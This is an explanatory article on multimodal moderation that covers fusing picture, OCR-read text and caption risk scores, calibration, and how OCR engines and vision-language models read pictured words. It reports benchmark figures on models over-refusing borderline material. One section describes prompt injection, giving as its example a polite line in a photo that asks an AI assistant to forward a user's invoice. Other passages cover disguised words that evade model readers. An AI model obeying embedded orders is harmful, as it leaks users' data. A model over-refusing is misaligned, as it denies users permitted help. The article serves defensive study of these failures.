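# Combining image and text risk signals when a harmless picture contains harmful words

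## A harmless picture with harmful words

Multimodal safety is the part of content moderation and AI safety that deals with material in more than one form, such as a photograph with a caption or a screenshot full of text. Social platforms need it to decide what to publish, and chatbot operators need it to decide what their models should answer. A recurring problem is an image that looks harmless but contains a written threat, slur or command. Separate checks on the picture and the words then disagree, and the system must combine them into one decision.

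Suppose someone posts a photo of a park bench with a threat written across it and a caption about the weather. A system that checks each part separately might give the picture a risk score of 0.02, the words in the picture 0.90 and the caption 0.05. Two of the three scores suggest that the post is harmless, and so does a plain average of all three (about 0.32), even though anyone who reads the words on the bench can see that it isn't.

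Now suppose a school prints an anti-bullying poster that quotes the same threat word for word above a line telling pupils where to get help. A text detector that receives only the quoted threat will give it 0.90 again because its input is the same, but this time the high score is misleading. A rule that uses the highest score blocks both the bench and the poster, while a rule that lets two low scores outweigh a high one allows both.

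### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A modality is a kind of input, such as image, text or speech. The bench post has two modalities but yields three signals, because its words reach the system in two ways. The caption arrives as text, but the threat is part of the image, so the system has to read it from the pixels to produce what is called the extracted text. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns pictured words into machine-readable text. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text, can also read the threat without a separate OCR step.

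A guard model judges whether an input or output breaks a safety policy. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen et al., 2025) defines its guard model as a function, $f(x \mid G) = (y, c, e)$, where $x$ is the material, in any mix of modalities, and $G$ is the set of policy guidelines. The output has a verdict $y$ (safe or unsafe), the categories $c$ that the material violates, and a written explanation $e$. Many other guard models return only the verdict. The correct verdict on the poster depends on $G$, because one policy may ban every threat in any setting while another may allow a campaign to quote one.

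A risk score is a number a detector gives for how likely or how severe a policy violation is. It decides nothing until someone sets a threshold, the value above which the system treats the material as unsafe. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, have a case that shows the difference. A user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. In one photograph the user is looking down on a rail yard, and in the other the user is standing on the track. They gave small vision-language models a safety instruction and compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers:

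$$s = \log\frac{p(\text{UNSAFE})}{p(\text{SAFE})}$$

The label is UNSAFE when $s$ is above zero, which means a relative probability above 50%. For Qwen3.5-2B, this probability was 8.5% for the rail yard and 26.9% for the track, and for LFM2.5-VL-3B it was 1.8% and 70.4%. Both models ranked the track as riskier, but Qwen3.5-2B labelled both scenes safe because 26.9% is below 50%. When Barrios and Barrios asked both models the question without a safety instruction, both answered with camera settings and did not mention the track. LFM2.5-VL-3B had therefore scored and labelled the track correctly, but a user would still have received no warning.

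Any cut between 8.5% and 26.9% would have fixed Qwen3.5-2B's labels for this pair, which makes it tempting to think that thresholds are the whole problem. They aren't. On the benchmark that supplied the train photographs, these two models ranked scenes better than any of the other twelve models in the study. Barrios and Barrios estimate that one better-placed threshold would close 32 to 45% of the gap between how well the two models rank and how well they label. Most of what remains comes from overlap: some safe scenes score higher than some unsafe ones, and no single cut can separate them. (These percentages are also not calibrated. Calibration is the match between scores and frequencies, so that a calibrated 0.8 means harmful in about 80% of such cases.)

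A threshold can lead the system to miss harm, as when it publishes the bench, or to block harmless material, as when it stops the poster. For chatbots, *HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures the first error as the attack success rate, the share of unsafe inputs that a model complies with, and the second as the refusal rate, the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly refuses.

Reducing one kind of error, refusing acceptable material or answering unsafe material, often increases the other. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLSU*, a benchmark from Apple, using an older model, Gemini-1.5. They included material they call borderline, which refers to a harmful subject, usually to teach or discuss, without aiming to promote harm, and which should be answered. When instructed to be harmless, the model refused 90.8% of the unsafe material but also 62.4% of the borderline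 material. When instructed to be helpful, it refused only 10.4% of the borderline material, but its refusals of unsafe material fell to 53.9%. The model had become more permissive with both kinds of material and was not much better at telling them apart. Changing the instruction is also unreliable. With Qwen2.5VL-32B, the helpful wording made both errors worse, raising refusals of borderline material from 23.4% to 30.7% and lowering refusals of unsafe material from 71.2% to 57.5%.

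### Safe and unsafe, alone and together

HoliSafe, a benchmark of 4,031 test questions about 1,796 images, gives each question a three-letter label. The first letter rates the image, the second the text, and the third the two taken together, with S for safe and U for unsafe. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) uses the same labels, counting wrongful refusals on SSS cases and missed harm on the other four kinds.

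| Label | Image | Text sent with it | Together | Everyday example | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | safe | safe | safe | A plain park bench, with "What wood is this?" | 682 |
| SSU | safe | safe | unsafe | A person on a rooftop, with "I want to fly" | 718 |
| SUU | safe | unsafe | unsafe | A plain park bench, with the threat typed as the caption | 899 |
| USU | unsafe | safe | unsafe | The bench with the threat across it, with "Lovely weather today" | 971 |
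| UUU | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | The bench with the threat across it, with a caption urging people to carry it out | 761 |

The rooftop example comes from Zhu and colleagues. SSU cases are hard for any system that scores the image and text separately, because both detectors can be right and the decision still wrong. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), an early benchmark for such cases, sets explicit criteria for calling an image or text safe. The image must come from a social media platform or a user's own camera, with no adversarial tampering, and must show no violence, pornography or discrimination. The text must also contain none of these and must not openly encourage anything illegal or dangerous. A rooftop photo and a wish to fly easily meet these criteria. Two accurate detectors would give them the same low scores as a photo of a bench and a question about wood, so a rule that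 receives only those scores can't tell the two posts apart.

The park bench belongs in the USU row even though its picture scored 0.02, because HoliSafe's annotation guide treats an image containing explicit harmful words as unsafe, whatever else it shows. The first U describes the whole image, including the words, while the 0.02 describes the scene without them. The second letter covers only the user's typed text. Anyone who tests a picture-only detector against HoliSafe's labels will record the bench as a miss, although the detector may have judged the scene correctly.

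The poster is harder to classify. Lee and colleagues treat clear prevention campaigns as safe when the subject is drugs or suicide. They give no such rule for bullying, but the same reasoning would make the poster SSS. Their guide is not entirely consistent, though, because it counts the word "suicide" in an image as unsafe and suicide prevention as safe, and most suicide prevention posters presumably contain the word.

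Adding a third grade, borderline, helps with this. Palaskar and colleagues rate the image, the text and the combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. Of the 27 possible patterns, 17 occurred in practice. The poster with an ordinary question about it would probably count as a borderline image, a safe text and a borderline combination, and borderline material should get a helpful answer. They also allow an unsafe image to be part of a borderline combination, for example when someone asks for information about a historical atrocity. HoliSafe doesn't include that pattern. Someone who photographs the bench with the threat on it and asks where to report it has sent an unsafe image with a safe question, and under HoliSafe's scheme the correct response is a refusal. That seems wrong, because the person is trying to do something about the threat.

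The rows also differ in how often models miss the harm. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o complied with 15.0% of SUU requests and 8.4% of UUU requests, but with 44.0% of USU and 46.5% of SSU. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a newer test found a similar pattern. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, in which 98.3% of responses were safe when the text expressed the harm and 53.3% when the harm lay in the image. They then reviewed 200 failures of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct by hand, half of them USU and half SSU. In 37%, the answer ignored the dangerous thing in the picture. In the other 63%, the model responded to it, even correctly naming a firearm, but raised no concern, so better image recognition alone would not have helped much in those cases.

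None of these figures isolates the park bench case, since the unsafe images include weapons and drugs as well as pictured words. Barrios and Barrios ran fourteen models on HoliSafe with the images removed. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores above a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is chance. The best model reached 0.914 from the request alone, compared with a best of 0.890 with the image present. HoliSafe's labels are a good vocabulary, but a model can score high on the benchmark by reading the request, so a high score may be weak evidence that it took in the picture.

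### Harmful words and unauthorised orders

So far the question about the bench picture has been whether its words are harmful to publish or to answer. An AI agent is a model that clicks, types and sends things on a user's behalf, often working from screenshots. When an agent reads words in a picture, there is a second question of whether it should do what they tell it to do.

The two questions can have different answers for the same words. The threat on the bench could be replaced with a polite line asking any AI assistant to open its user's mailbox and forward the latest invoice to a certain address. A detector built for threats and slurs could reasonably score that line near zero, because it contains no insult or violence, but an agent that obeyed it would leak the invoice. This is prompt injection, which is text placed in outside material to make a model follow someone other than its user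 or operator. The original threat is harmful to publish, but it gives an agent no instructions, so an agent looking for a picnic spot can read it and carry on with its task. The poster's line telling pupils to call a helpline is fine to publish, but an agent that placed the call because of it would be acting without authority.

The answer to the second question depends on who wrote the words and whether that person may direct the agent. "Forward the latest invoice" is a legitimate order when the user types it and an intrusion when it appears in a photograph on a web page. A score computed from the wording alone can't distinguish the two cases.

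Benchmarks tend to treat prompt injection as another kind of harmful content. Palaskar and colleagues include it under "Jailbreaks", one of 15 harm categories alongside hate speech, weapons and gore, and count an attempt whether or not it succeeds. This is sensible for a chatbot, which only has to decide whether to engage. For an agent, the category covers injections that look malicious but misses those that look like ordinary office requests, which are arguably more dangerous.

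In rough outline, the system first reads the words in the image, using OCR or a vision-language model, and keeps them separate from the caption. It then either scores the picture, the extracted text and the caption separately and combines the scores (late fusion), or gives all three to one model for a joint judgement. If the signals disagree, it needs some way to tell whether the words are incidental, as on a bench, or the main message, as on a poster. It also has to record when a check fails, for example because the lettering is too blurred to read, so that the failure isn't mistaken for a finding of no harm. An agent must also work out whether the words are an order and, if so, whose. Finally, the system allows the material or action, asks the user for confirmation, hands the case to a human reviewer, or blocks it.

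## Reading the words and scoring each part

In a system that scores each part separately, an OCR engine has to read the threat on the park bench before a text classifier can score it. The engine usually uses one model to find the text and then another to read it.

### From pixels to a transcript

*PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current engine of this kind from Baidu. Its detection model estimates whether each pixel belongs to text, and the engine draws a box around each line. The engine cuts out each line, scales it to a height of 48 pixels and passes it to the recognition model, which turns it into a row of positions from left to right and predicts either a character or a blank at each one. The engine then merges adjacent repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so k, k, i, l, blank, l becomes "kill". Because each letter has to come from a particular strip of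 the picture, the model can't easily make up a sentence that isn't there.

Both passes make mistakes. Those of the first are harder to notice, because a line that the detector misses leaves no trace in the transcript. Zhang and colleagues measure detection by the harmonic mean of precision $P$ (the share of boxes that match real text) and recall $R$ (the share of real text that gets a box):

$$H = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

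The largest version of the engine reached 86.2% on Baidu's in-house benchmark. On a separate sample of 600 images, $H$ fell from 89.7% at the original size to 76.3% at about a third of that size, so a platform that runs OCR on thumbnails to save money will miss more lines. The recognition model read 83.2% of lines correctly. The reading changed for about a quarter of lines when the crop around them was loosened, so some errors come from the placement of the box and have little to do with the lettering.

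The later steps need more than a transcript. AWS's *DetectText*, the reference page for Amazon's text-reading service, shows that each word and line comes with a confidence value, a box and a finer outline, and that each word also has the number of the line it belongs to. The confidence runs from 0 to 100 and, according to AWS's *TextDetection*, covers the accuracy of both the text and its position, so it isn't simply the probability that the word is right. It also isn't a risk score, since an engine can report 99% confidence in its reading of a threat.

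The system can use the words' positions to put them back in reading order, and it should join the lines before scoring them. DetectText returns a sentence that runs over several lines as several items, so if the threat covers two slats of the bench, a classifier that scores line by line gets two fragments, and perhaps neither looks like a threat. DetectText also lets the caller discard words below a minimum confidence or size, which keeps noise out of the transcript. But scratched or hand-painted lettering is likely to get a low confidence, and dropping one word can make a threat look harmless. It is safer to keep the doubtful word with its confidence attached, or to keep several candidate readings with a probability for each.

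The extracted text and the caption then go to a text classifier in separate calls, so that each gets its own score, and the pixels go to an image classifier. Microsoft's *Community Sift Now Supports Optical Character Recognition (OCR)* (2024) describes a commercial version of the text step, which reads the words in an image, applies the customer's existing text policy to them and returns a pass or a fail.

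### OCR engines and vision-language models

A vision-language model can replace this chain by reading and judging the image in one step. It may also read the bench more accurately, since the threat was probably handwritten. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Baidu's engine read 67.8% of handwritten English lines correctly, while Qwen3-VL-235B read 73.2% and Gemini-3.1-Pro 73.0%. The engine did better on most other material, scoring 94.1% on printed English against 90.5% for Gemini, and 83.2% overall against 74.9% for the best vision-language model. It was also much better at locating text, where the best vision-language model scored 46.8%. The engine's developers ran these benchmarks themselves, but they had little reason to exaggerate their rivals' lead on handwriting.

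The main weakness of vision-language models as readers is that they sometimes replace the written word with the one that the context suggests. *When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models on 781 generated scenes, each containing a misspelt word in a setting that suggests the correct one, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. Each model had to return only the text inside a red outline. All 15 sometimes returned the correctly spelt word instead, at rates from 8.45% to 58.51%. GPT-5.5 did so in 19.5% of cases with clear lettering and 40.2% with blurred lettering. Cheng and colleagues designed the scenes to provoke this error, so the rates are not estimates of everyday accuracy.

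Much of the effect came from the text's surroundings. Cropping the image to the text reduced GPT-5.2's rewriting from 29.6% to 5.6% and raised its correct readings from 67.4% to 89.9%. Painting the surroundings grey, which leaves the letters at their original size, reduced rewriting to 11.0%, so part of the gain from cropping may come from enlarging the letters. Letting the model reason first did not solve the problem. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B rewrote 37.9% of the words, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary version, although the largest Qwen3-VL model showed no such difference. When the printed word was "uher", the 8B model's reasoning included the printed letters, then doubts about them, and finally the answer "usher".

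Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, compared traditional OCR engines with vision-language models on rendered pages in which some words had been altered. On English pages, the alterations added at most 0.72 percentage points to the word error rate of two traditional engines, Tesseract and docTR, but up to 6.9 points to that of general-purpose vision-language models. When a word's letters were scrambled, some models restored the original word instead of copying what was on the page. This accounted for 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes on scrambled words and 59% of those made by olmOCR-2, a vision-language model specialised for OCR. The traditional engines and Gemini 3 Flash never restored a word. In Cheng and colleagues' scenes, however, Gemini 3 Flash rewrote 11.0% of the clear signs, so a model that copies a plain page accurately may still change words to fit the scene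 in a photograph. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, also tested altered characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic, and found that all five vision-language models departed further from the printed text than either traditional system.

Rewriting could help or hurt moderation. People misspell slurs on purpose to get past word filters, and a reader that restores the usual spelling would make those slurs detectable. But rewriting could also replace a harmful word with an innocent one that suits the scene, or turn a typo into a slur. Short words seem the most likely to be rewritten, and many threats depend on a short word. Lee, Ak and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and found that it restored 8 to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. None of these studies focuses on harmful language, so it is unclear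 which effect is larger in practice.

Invented text is a more straightforward problem, because acting on it means accusing someone of writing words they never wrote. In Baidu's test for invented text, 93.2% of outputs from Baidu's own engine contained none, compared with 72.6 to 85.0% for four vision-language models.

The cropping results suggest a compromise in which a dedicated detector finds the lines of text and passes each crop to an OCR engine, a vision-language model, or both. If the two transcripts differ, the system can score both. Reviewers can also inspect the transcripts. When a vision-language model reads and judges in one step and labels the bench safe, its verdict alone doesn't show whether it missed the words, misread them, or read them correctly and classified them as harmless.

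### Disguised words

Some people disguise the words in an image so that human readers will notice them and software won't. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, built a benchmark called CamHarmTI with more than 4,500 such posts and three kinds of disguise. Four people who knew they should look for words found them in 95.75 to 98.25% of posts, depending on the disguise. On the hardest kind, none of the 12 vision-language models tested scored above 2.1%, although eight of them could read at least 96% of the texts when they appeared in plain black on white. On the easiest kind, the models scored from 28.8% to 90.6%.

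The human figures come from people who knew to look for hidden words. Another 114 participants, who had no such warning, recognised the posts as harmful 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the disguise and the screen they used. That is still far better than most of the models did on the harder disguises.

The models tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Larger models from the same family had no clear advantage, but training helped. When Li and colleagues trained only the vision part of Qwen2.5VL-7B, on 500 posts of each kind, its reading rate on the hardest disguise rose from 0.5% to 89.3%. So the gap doesn't look like a fixed limit of these models. But the improvement is for disguises the model was trained on, and someone who wants to evade it can try a new one.

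Some models classified posts as harmful without reading the hidden word. On the hardest disguise, LLaVA1.5-13B recognised 38.9% of the posts as harmful but read the word in only 0.4%. The benchmark contains only harmful posts, so it doesn't measure how often the models would also classify harmless pictures as harmful.

### When a zero means "not checked"

A classifier can give content it never checked the same score as content it checked and found harmless. This happens with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that scores text and images. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide lists 13 categories of harm. Six of them, covering violence, self-harm and sexual content, work for both text and images. The other seven work only for text: hate, harassment and illicit advice, each with a more violent variant, and sexual content involving minors. If an application sends only an image, the endpoint returns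 a score of 0 for those seven. This was still the case in late November 2026.

An application that sends only the bench photo therefore gets no harassment score for the threat, and a slur that appears only in an image gets no hate score. To get these scores, the application has to transcribe the words and submit them as text.

The zero may be only approximate. In OpenAI's sample response for a frame from a war film, violence scores 0.86 and hate about 0.0000003. In a result from a developer's forum post, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, hate, harassment and illicit content score exactly 0 and violence scores 0.35. An application can't tell from a zero or near-zero score whether a check took place. It has to read another field, `category_applied_input_types`, which lists the kinds of input that each score applies to. The list for hate is empty in the war-film example.

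A caption makes the mistake easier to miss. If the application sends the bench photo with the caption "Lovely weather today", the endpoint can return a real harassment score, and the list for that category presumably contains "text". But that score covers only the caption, and the words on the bench are still unchecked. The application has to record which part each check covered, and sending the transcript separately keeps that record clear.

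Checks can also fail. Developers can ask OpenAI for moderation scores alongside a model's answer, but if the moderation step can't finish, the result may contain an error instead of scores. The model still generates its answer, so an application that only looks for a positive flag would show that answer unchecked. OpenAI's sample code stops on an error, and the November version of its JavaScript sample also stops if the moderation result is missing. AWS's reading service has similar errors, for instance when an image is too large or requests arrive too fast. An application shouldn't confuse these errors with a successful call that returns an empty list.

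A small calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose that 2% of the images with words on some platform are harmful, and that a text check catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. If the check runs and flags nothing, the probability of harm is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.10}{0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.98 \times 0.95} \approx 0.002$$

If the check never ran, the probability stays at 0.02, about nine times higher. Storing a zero in both cases erases that difference, so each score needs a status stored next to it, such as "scored", "category not supported", "failed" or "no text found".

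"No text found" needs its own status because it is the least certain of these results. It is correct for a photo of a plain park bench, but the system would also record it if the detector missed the line of text or someone disguised the words well enough. In those cases, the output would not show that the text had gone unchecked.

A check that does run may still be weak. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy figures for text only, from tests at the model's release in September 2024. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Threatening harassment, which is probably where the bench belongs, came out lowest of the 13 categories at 0.637, compared with 0.790 for hate and 0.950 for sexual content. (The measure also depends on how common a category is in the test data, so the ranking is rough.)

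### One severity for picture, words and caption

Microsoft's documentation describes a service that can read the words in an image and analyse them together with the picture. An application sends the service an image, optional attached text and a required setting called `enableOcr`, which must be on for the service to read the words. This saves the developer from building a separate transcription step, but if the developer forgets to turn the setting on, the words in the image won't be analysed.

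Microsoft's service recognises at most 1,000 characters in an image and drops the rest. Attached text has a separate limit of 1,000 characters. The text on a bench or a poster fits easily, but the text in a screenshot may not. The dense English pages that Lee, Ak and colleagues rendered averaged about 3,500 characters, so the service would read less than a third of one. AWS's limit of 100 words per image would cover about a sixth. For an animation, Microsoft's service analyses only the first frame and does not check words that appear later. A developer can work around both limits by cutting long screenshots into pieces and submitting several frames, which takes more calls.

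The service returns one severity score for each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's launch post, *Multimodal Public Preview Blog* (Shao, 2024), lists the possible values as 0, 2, 4 and 6. They grade how serious the content is, so a 4 doesn't mean that harm is twice as likely as with a 2.

In Microsoft's example, the request combines an image with a typed threat, and the response gives a severity of 2 for hate and 0 for everything else. The response doesn't include a transcript of the words in the image or their position, and it doesn't show whether the picture, those words or the typed text led to the 2. It also has no field for text that went over the limit. A human reviewer who opens the bench photo will see the problem immediately, but an automatic rule that treats pictured words differently from captions lacks the information it needs. Sending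 the image again with OCR off, or without the attached text, and comparing the severities would partly show which input led to the score. The comparison would be imperfect because an image model may recognise some words without OCR.

### A two-stage pipeline in practice

*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few separate tests on images whose risk lies in their words. KidsNanny is a commercial child-safety system with two stages. In the first, which takes 11.7 milliseconds, an image classifier gives a safety probability and an object detector lists what is in the picture. In the second, an OCR engine extracts the text, and a 7-billion-parameter language model receives that text and the object labels and returns a verdict and an explanation. The language model does not receive the pixels. Together, the two stages take about 120 milliseconds.

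The second stage runs if the first finds the image unsafe or ambiguous, or if the OCR module detects text. The bench would qualify only because of its text, since the scene looks harmless. Checking for text requires some search of every image, but Panchal and colleagues place the OCR engine in the second stage, so a harmless picture without text may take longer than 11.7 milliseconds to process. For the school poster, the language model would receive both the helpline message and the quoted threat, so it might recognise the poster's purpose. It would have no information about the size of either line unless the system also passed on their positions.

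They tested the system on the sexual-content category of UnsafeBench, a benchmark for image safety classifiers, with 683 unsafe and 371 safe images. The picture alone was enough to classify 80.27% of the images correctly, and adding the second stage raised accuracy to 81.40%. That is 12 more correct classifications out of 1,054, with ten fewer false alarms and two more unsafe images caught.

The picture was not enough for a subset of 44 images whose risk lay mainly in the text, 25 of them unsafe and 19 safe. KidsNanny caught all 25 unsafe ones with a precision of 75.76%. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unsafe, so the number of false alarms $F$ follows from

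$$\frac{25}{25 + F} = 0.7576, \qquad F = 8$$

KidsNanny therefore flagged 8 of the 19 safe images, or 42%. The same calculation can be done for LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma 2, two guard models built on vision-language models. Google excludes harm that arises from the combination of words and picture from ShieldGemma 2's scope.

| System | Unsafe images caught (of 25) | Safe images flagged (of 19) | Precision | Time per image |
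|---|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny | 25 | 8 | 75.76% | 122 ms |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 21 | 14 | 60.00% | 1,136 ms |
| LlavaGuard | 14 | 7 | 66.67% | 4,138 ms |

KidsNanny caught every unsafe image and was much faster, but its false alarms would be a serious problem on an ordinary platform. More than half of the images in this subset were unsafe. If only one in a hundred were, the same error rates would produce about 42 false alarms for each unsafe image caught.

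The sample is also very small. A system that catches 89% of such images on average would still catch all 25 about one time in twenty. The developers ran the test themselves and chose which images belonged in the subset, although the people sorting the images did not see the models' outputs. The test covers only sexual content, so it doesn't show how well the pipeline would handle threats or slurs.

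Two further problems make the comparison hard to rely on. Panchal and colleagues credit the perfect result to the OCR stage, but they did not run the first stage alone on the 44 images. That stage wrongly flagged 133 of the 371 safe images in the full set, so it may have flagged many of the 25 unsafe images among the 44 without any help from OCR. The figures for ShieldGemma 2 also contradict each other. Its recall of 93.56% on the full set means it missed 44 unsafe images, but its recall of 40% on a subset of 155 unsafe images with both visual content and text means it missed 93. Those 155 images are part of the full set, so the two figures can't both be right unless the settings changed between runs.

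## Combining separate risk scores into one number

Once each part of a post has its own score, the system must combine them into a single number that it can compare with a threshold. The park bench post scores 0.02 for the picture, 0.90 for the extracted text and 0.05 for the caption. The examples below use a threshold of 0.5, but in a real system the threshold would depend on how harmful each kind of error is.

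### Three simple rules

The most familiar rule is a weighted average:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of part $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. With equal weights, the bench post gets $(0.02 + 0.90 + 0.05)/3 \approx 0.32$, so the system publishes the threat.

Averaging works well when several instruments measure the same thing and their errors partly cancel, as with three thermometers in one room. If three classifiers had each scored the words on the bench, their average would probably be better than any single score. But here the picture score is about a bench and the caption score is about the weather. Both scores are correct, but neither is evidence about the threat, and including them lowers the average as if they were evidence against it. Adding more harmless material would lower it further. A fourth part with a score of zero would bring the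 average down to 0.24.

Changing the weights doesn't solve this. A part can push the average over the threshold on its own only if its share of the total weight is larger than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, only one part can have a share that large. The extracted text would need about 54% of the weight for the bench post to reach 0.5. The picture would then have less than half, so a plainly violent photo with harmless words would pass.

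Something similar can happen inside a single guard model that takes text and image together. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that adding a robot's camera view to the text lowered one model's false alarms from 26.76% to 18.12%. The paper attributes this to the image diluting the safety signal, which also lets more attacks through.

The maximum, $R_{\max} = \max_i s_i$, avoids dilution and gives the bench post 0.90. It assumes that a post is as risky as its worst part, and that a given score means the same thing whichever detector produced it. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI moderation* describes a tool that applies this rule to categories of harm, rejecting a text if the highest category score exceeds a threshold or if OpenAI's model has already flagged it. But one mistaken detector decides the outcome. The maximum also ignores every score but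 the highest, so a post with three scores of 0.45 gets the same result as a post with one 0.45 and two zeros.

The noisy-OR rule treats each part as an independent possible cause of harm:

$$R_{\text{OR}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i)$$

The noisy-OR treats each score as the probability that the part is harmful. The post is harmless only if every part is, so the formula multiplies the probabilities that each part is harmless and subtracts the product from 1. For the bench post, this gives $1 - 0.98 \times 0.10 \times 0.95 \approx 0.91$. The result is never lower than the highest score, so a harmless picture can't dilute harmful words. But small scores add up: if a system cuts a long screenshot into 20 pieces to get round a character limit, and each piece scores 0.05, the maximum is 0.05 while the noisy-OR is 0.64.

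| Post | Scores (picture, extracted text, caption) | Mean | Maximum | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat on the bench, harmless caption | 0.02, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Threat on the bench, repeated in the caption | 0.02, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Ambiguous words on the bench, harmless caption | 0.02, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Ambiguous words on the bench, repeated in the caption | 0.02, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
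| All three parts slightly suspicious | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

There are also rules between the sum and the maximum. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, tested one on photographs of factory products, where one detector might notice a scratch and another a missing nut:

$$S = \Big(\sum_i s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

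With $p = 1$ this is the plain sum, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. With $p = 6$, the rule reached an AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 90.6% for the sum and 89.0% for a maximum. The paper's explanation is that a sum dilutes one strong signal while a maximum overreacts to one false alarm. The claim about false alarms is doubtful, because the combined score $S$ is never lower than the maximum of the same scores, so a lone false alarm raises it at least as much. The rule more likely beats the maximum because it gives some credit to a second suspicious signal. The maximum in this comparison also used ranks instead of scores, which may explain part of the gap.

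### Putting scores on one scale

All of these rules can go wrong if 0.90 from one detector means something different from 0.90 from another. To check a detector's calibration, one can sort its verdicts into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of verdicts that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the differences:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

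where $n_b$ of the $N$ verdicts fall in group $b$. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured this for general-purpose language models acting as text moderators. All six were overconfident, and among the five that Hu ranked, the error ran from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. These are small, old models, and newer detectors may do better. Good calibration also doesn't make a good moderator, since OLMo missed 54% of the harmful content.

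A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of a score by a constant $T$ fitted on labelled examples:

$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The best value of $T$ was 2.7 for OLMo and 9.0 for Llama, and the correction cut the calibration error of the six models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. A raw 0.90 becomes 0.69 for OLMo but only 0.56 for Llama. The correction doesn't change the order of posts within one model or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but it can change the order between models. For example, a raw 0.85 from OLMo becomes 0.66, while a raw 0.90 from Llama becomes 0.56, so taking the maximum of the raw scores would have picked the weaker warning.

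Combining corrected scores with a noisy-OR can overstate the risk when harm is rarer on the platform than in the calibration data. Hu fitted the temperatures on a test set in which about half the items were harmful. Take a harmless post whose three parts each have a raw score of 0.02. OLMo's temperature raises each score to 0.19, and the noisy-OR of the three is 0.47, almost enough to block the post. The corrected scores reflect the test set's 50% rate of harm, and the noisy-OR counts that rate three times. If only 2% of such parts are harmful on the platform, the odds for each part need to be multiplied by $0.02/0.98$, which lowers each score to about 0.005 and the noisy-OR to 0.014. A platform should therefore calibrate its detectors on its own traffic, or at least correct for the difference in harm rates.

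Li, Yu and colleagues put their detectors on one scale using only normal examples. They divided each detector's score by the value that 99% of normal images stayed below, so a result of 1 or more is unusually high for that detector. Suppose this limit is 0.10 for an image classifier and 0.60 for a text classifier. An image score of 0.30 then becomes 3, while a text score of 0.60 becomes 1. The examples are easy to collect because harmless posts are plentiful, but the rescaled scores aren't probabilities, so they shouldn't be combined with a noisy-OR.

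The best correction may differ even between two uses of the same model. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compared several corrections and found that temperature scaling helped more when guard models judged a chatbot's responses, while estimating the model's bias from an almost empty input generally worked better for users' prompts.

Commercial scores need the same care. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the endpoint's scores as calibrated to the probability of a violation, so they are reasonable inputs for a noisy-OR, although OpenAI can't have calibrated them on each customer's posts. A cut-off of 0.5 isn't universal either. The image in the forum post *Understanding category_scores moderation values* failed moderation with a violence score of 0.35. Averaging OpenAI's scores with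 Microsoft's severity levels would be meaningless without converting them to a common scale.

### The same evidence counted twice

If the caption under the bench photo repeats the words on the bench, the same text classifier scores the same sentence twice and repeats any error. The noisy-OR still counts the second score as new evidence. This does little damage when the words are a threat scoring 0.90, because the combined score only rises from 0.91 to 0.99. It matters more for an ambiguous line, such as a song lyric that scores 0.40. With a harmless caption, the combined score is 0.44 and the post goes through, but if the user quotes the lyric in the caption, the score rises to 0.65 and the system blocks the post.

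A simple remedy is to compare the transcript with the caption first. If they are nearly the same, the system uses only the higher of their two scores. The same approach works for the 20 pieces of a screenshot. The system takes the maximum score within the image, then uses a noisy-OR to combine the scores of the different parts of the post.

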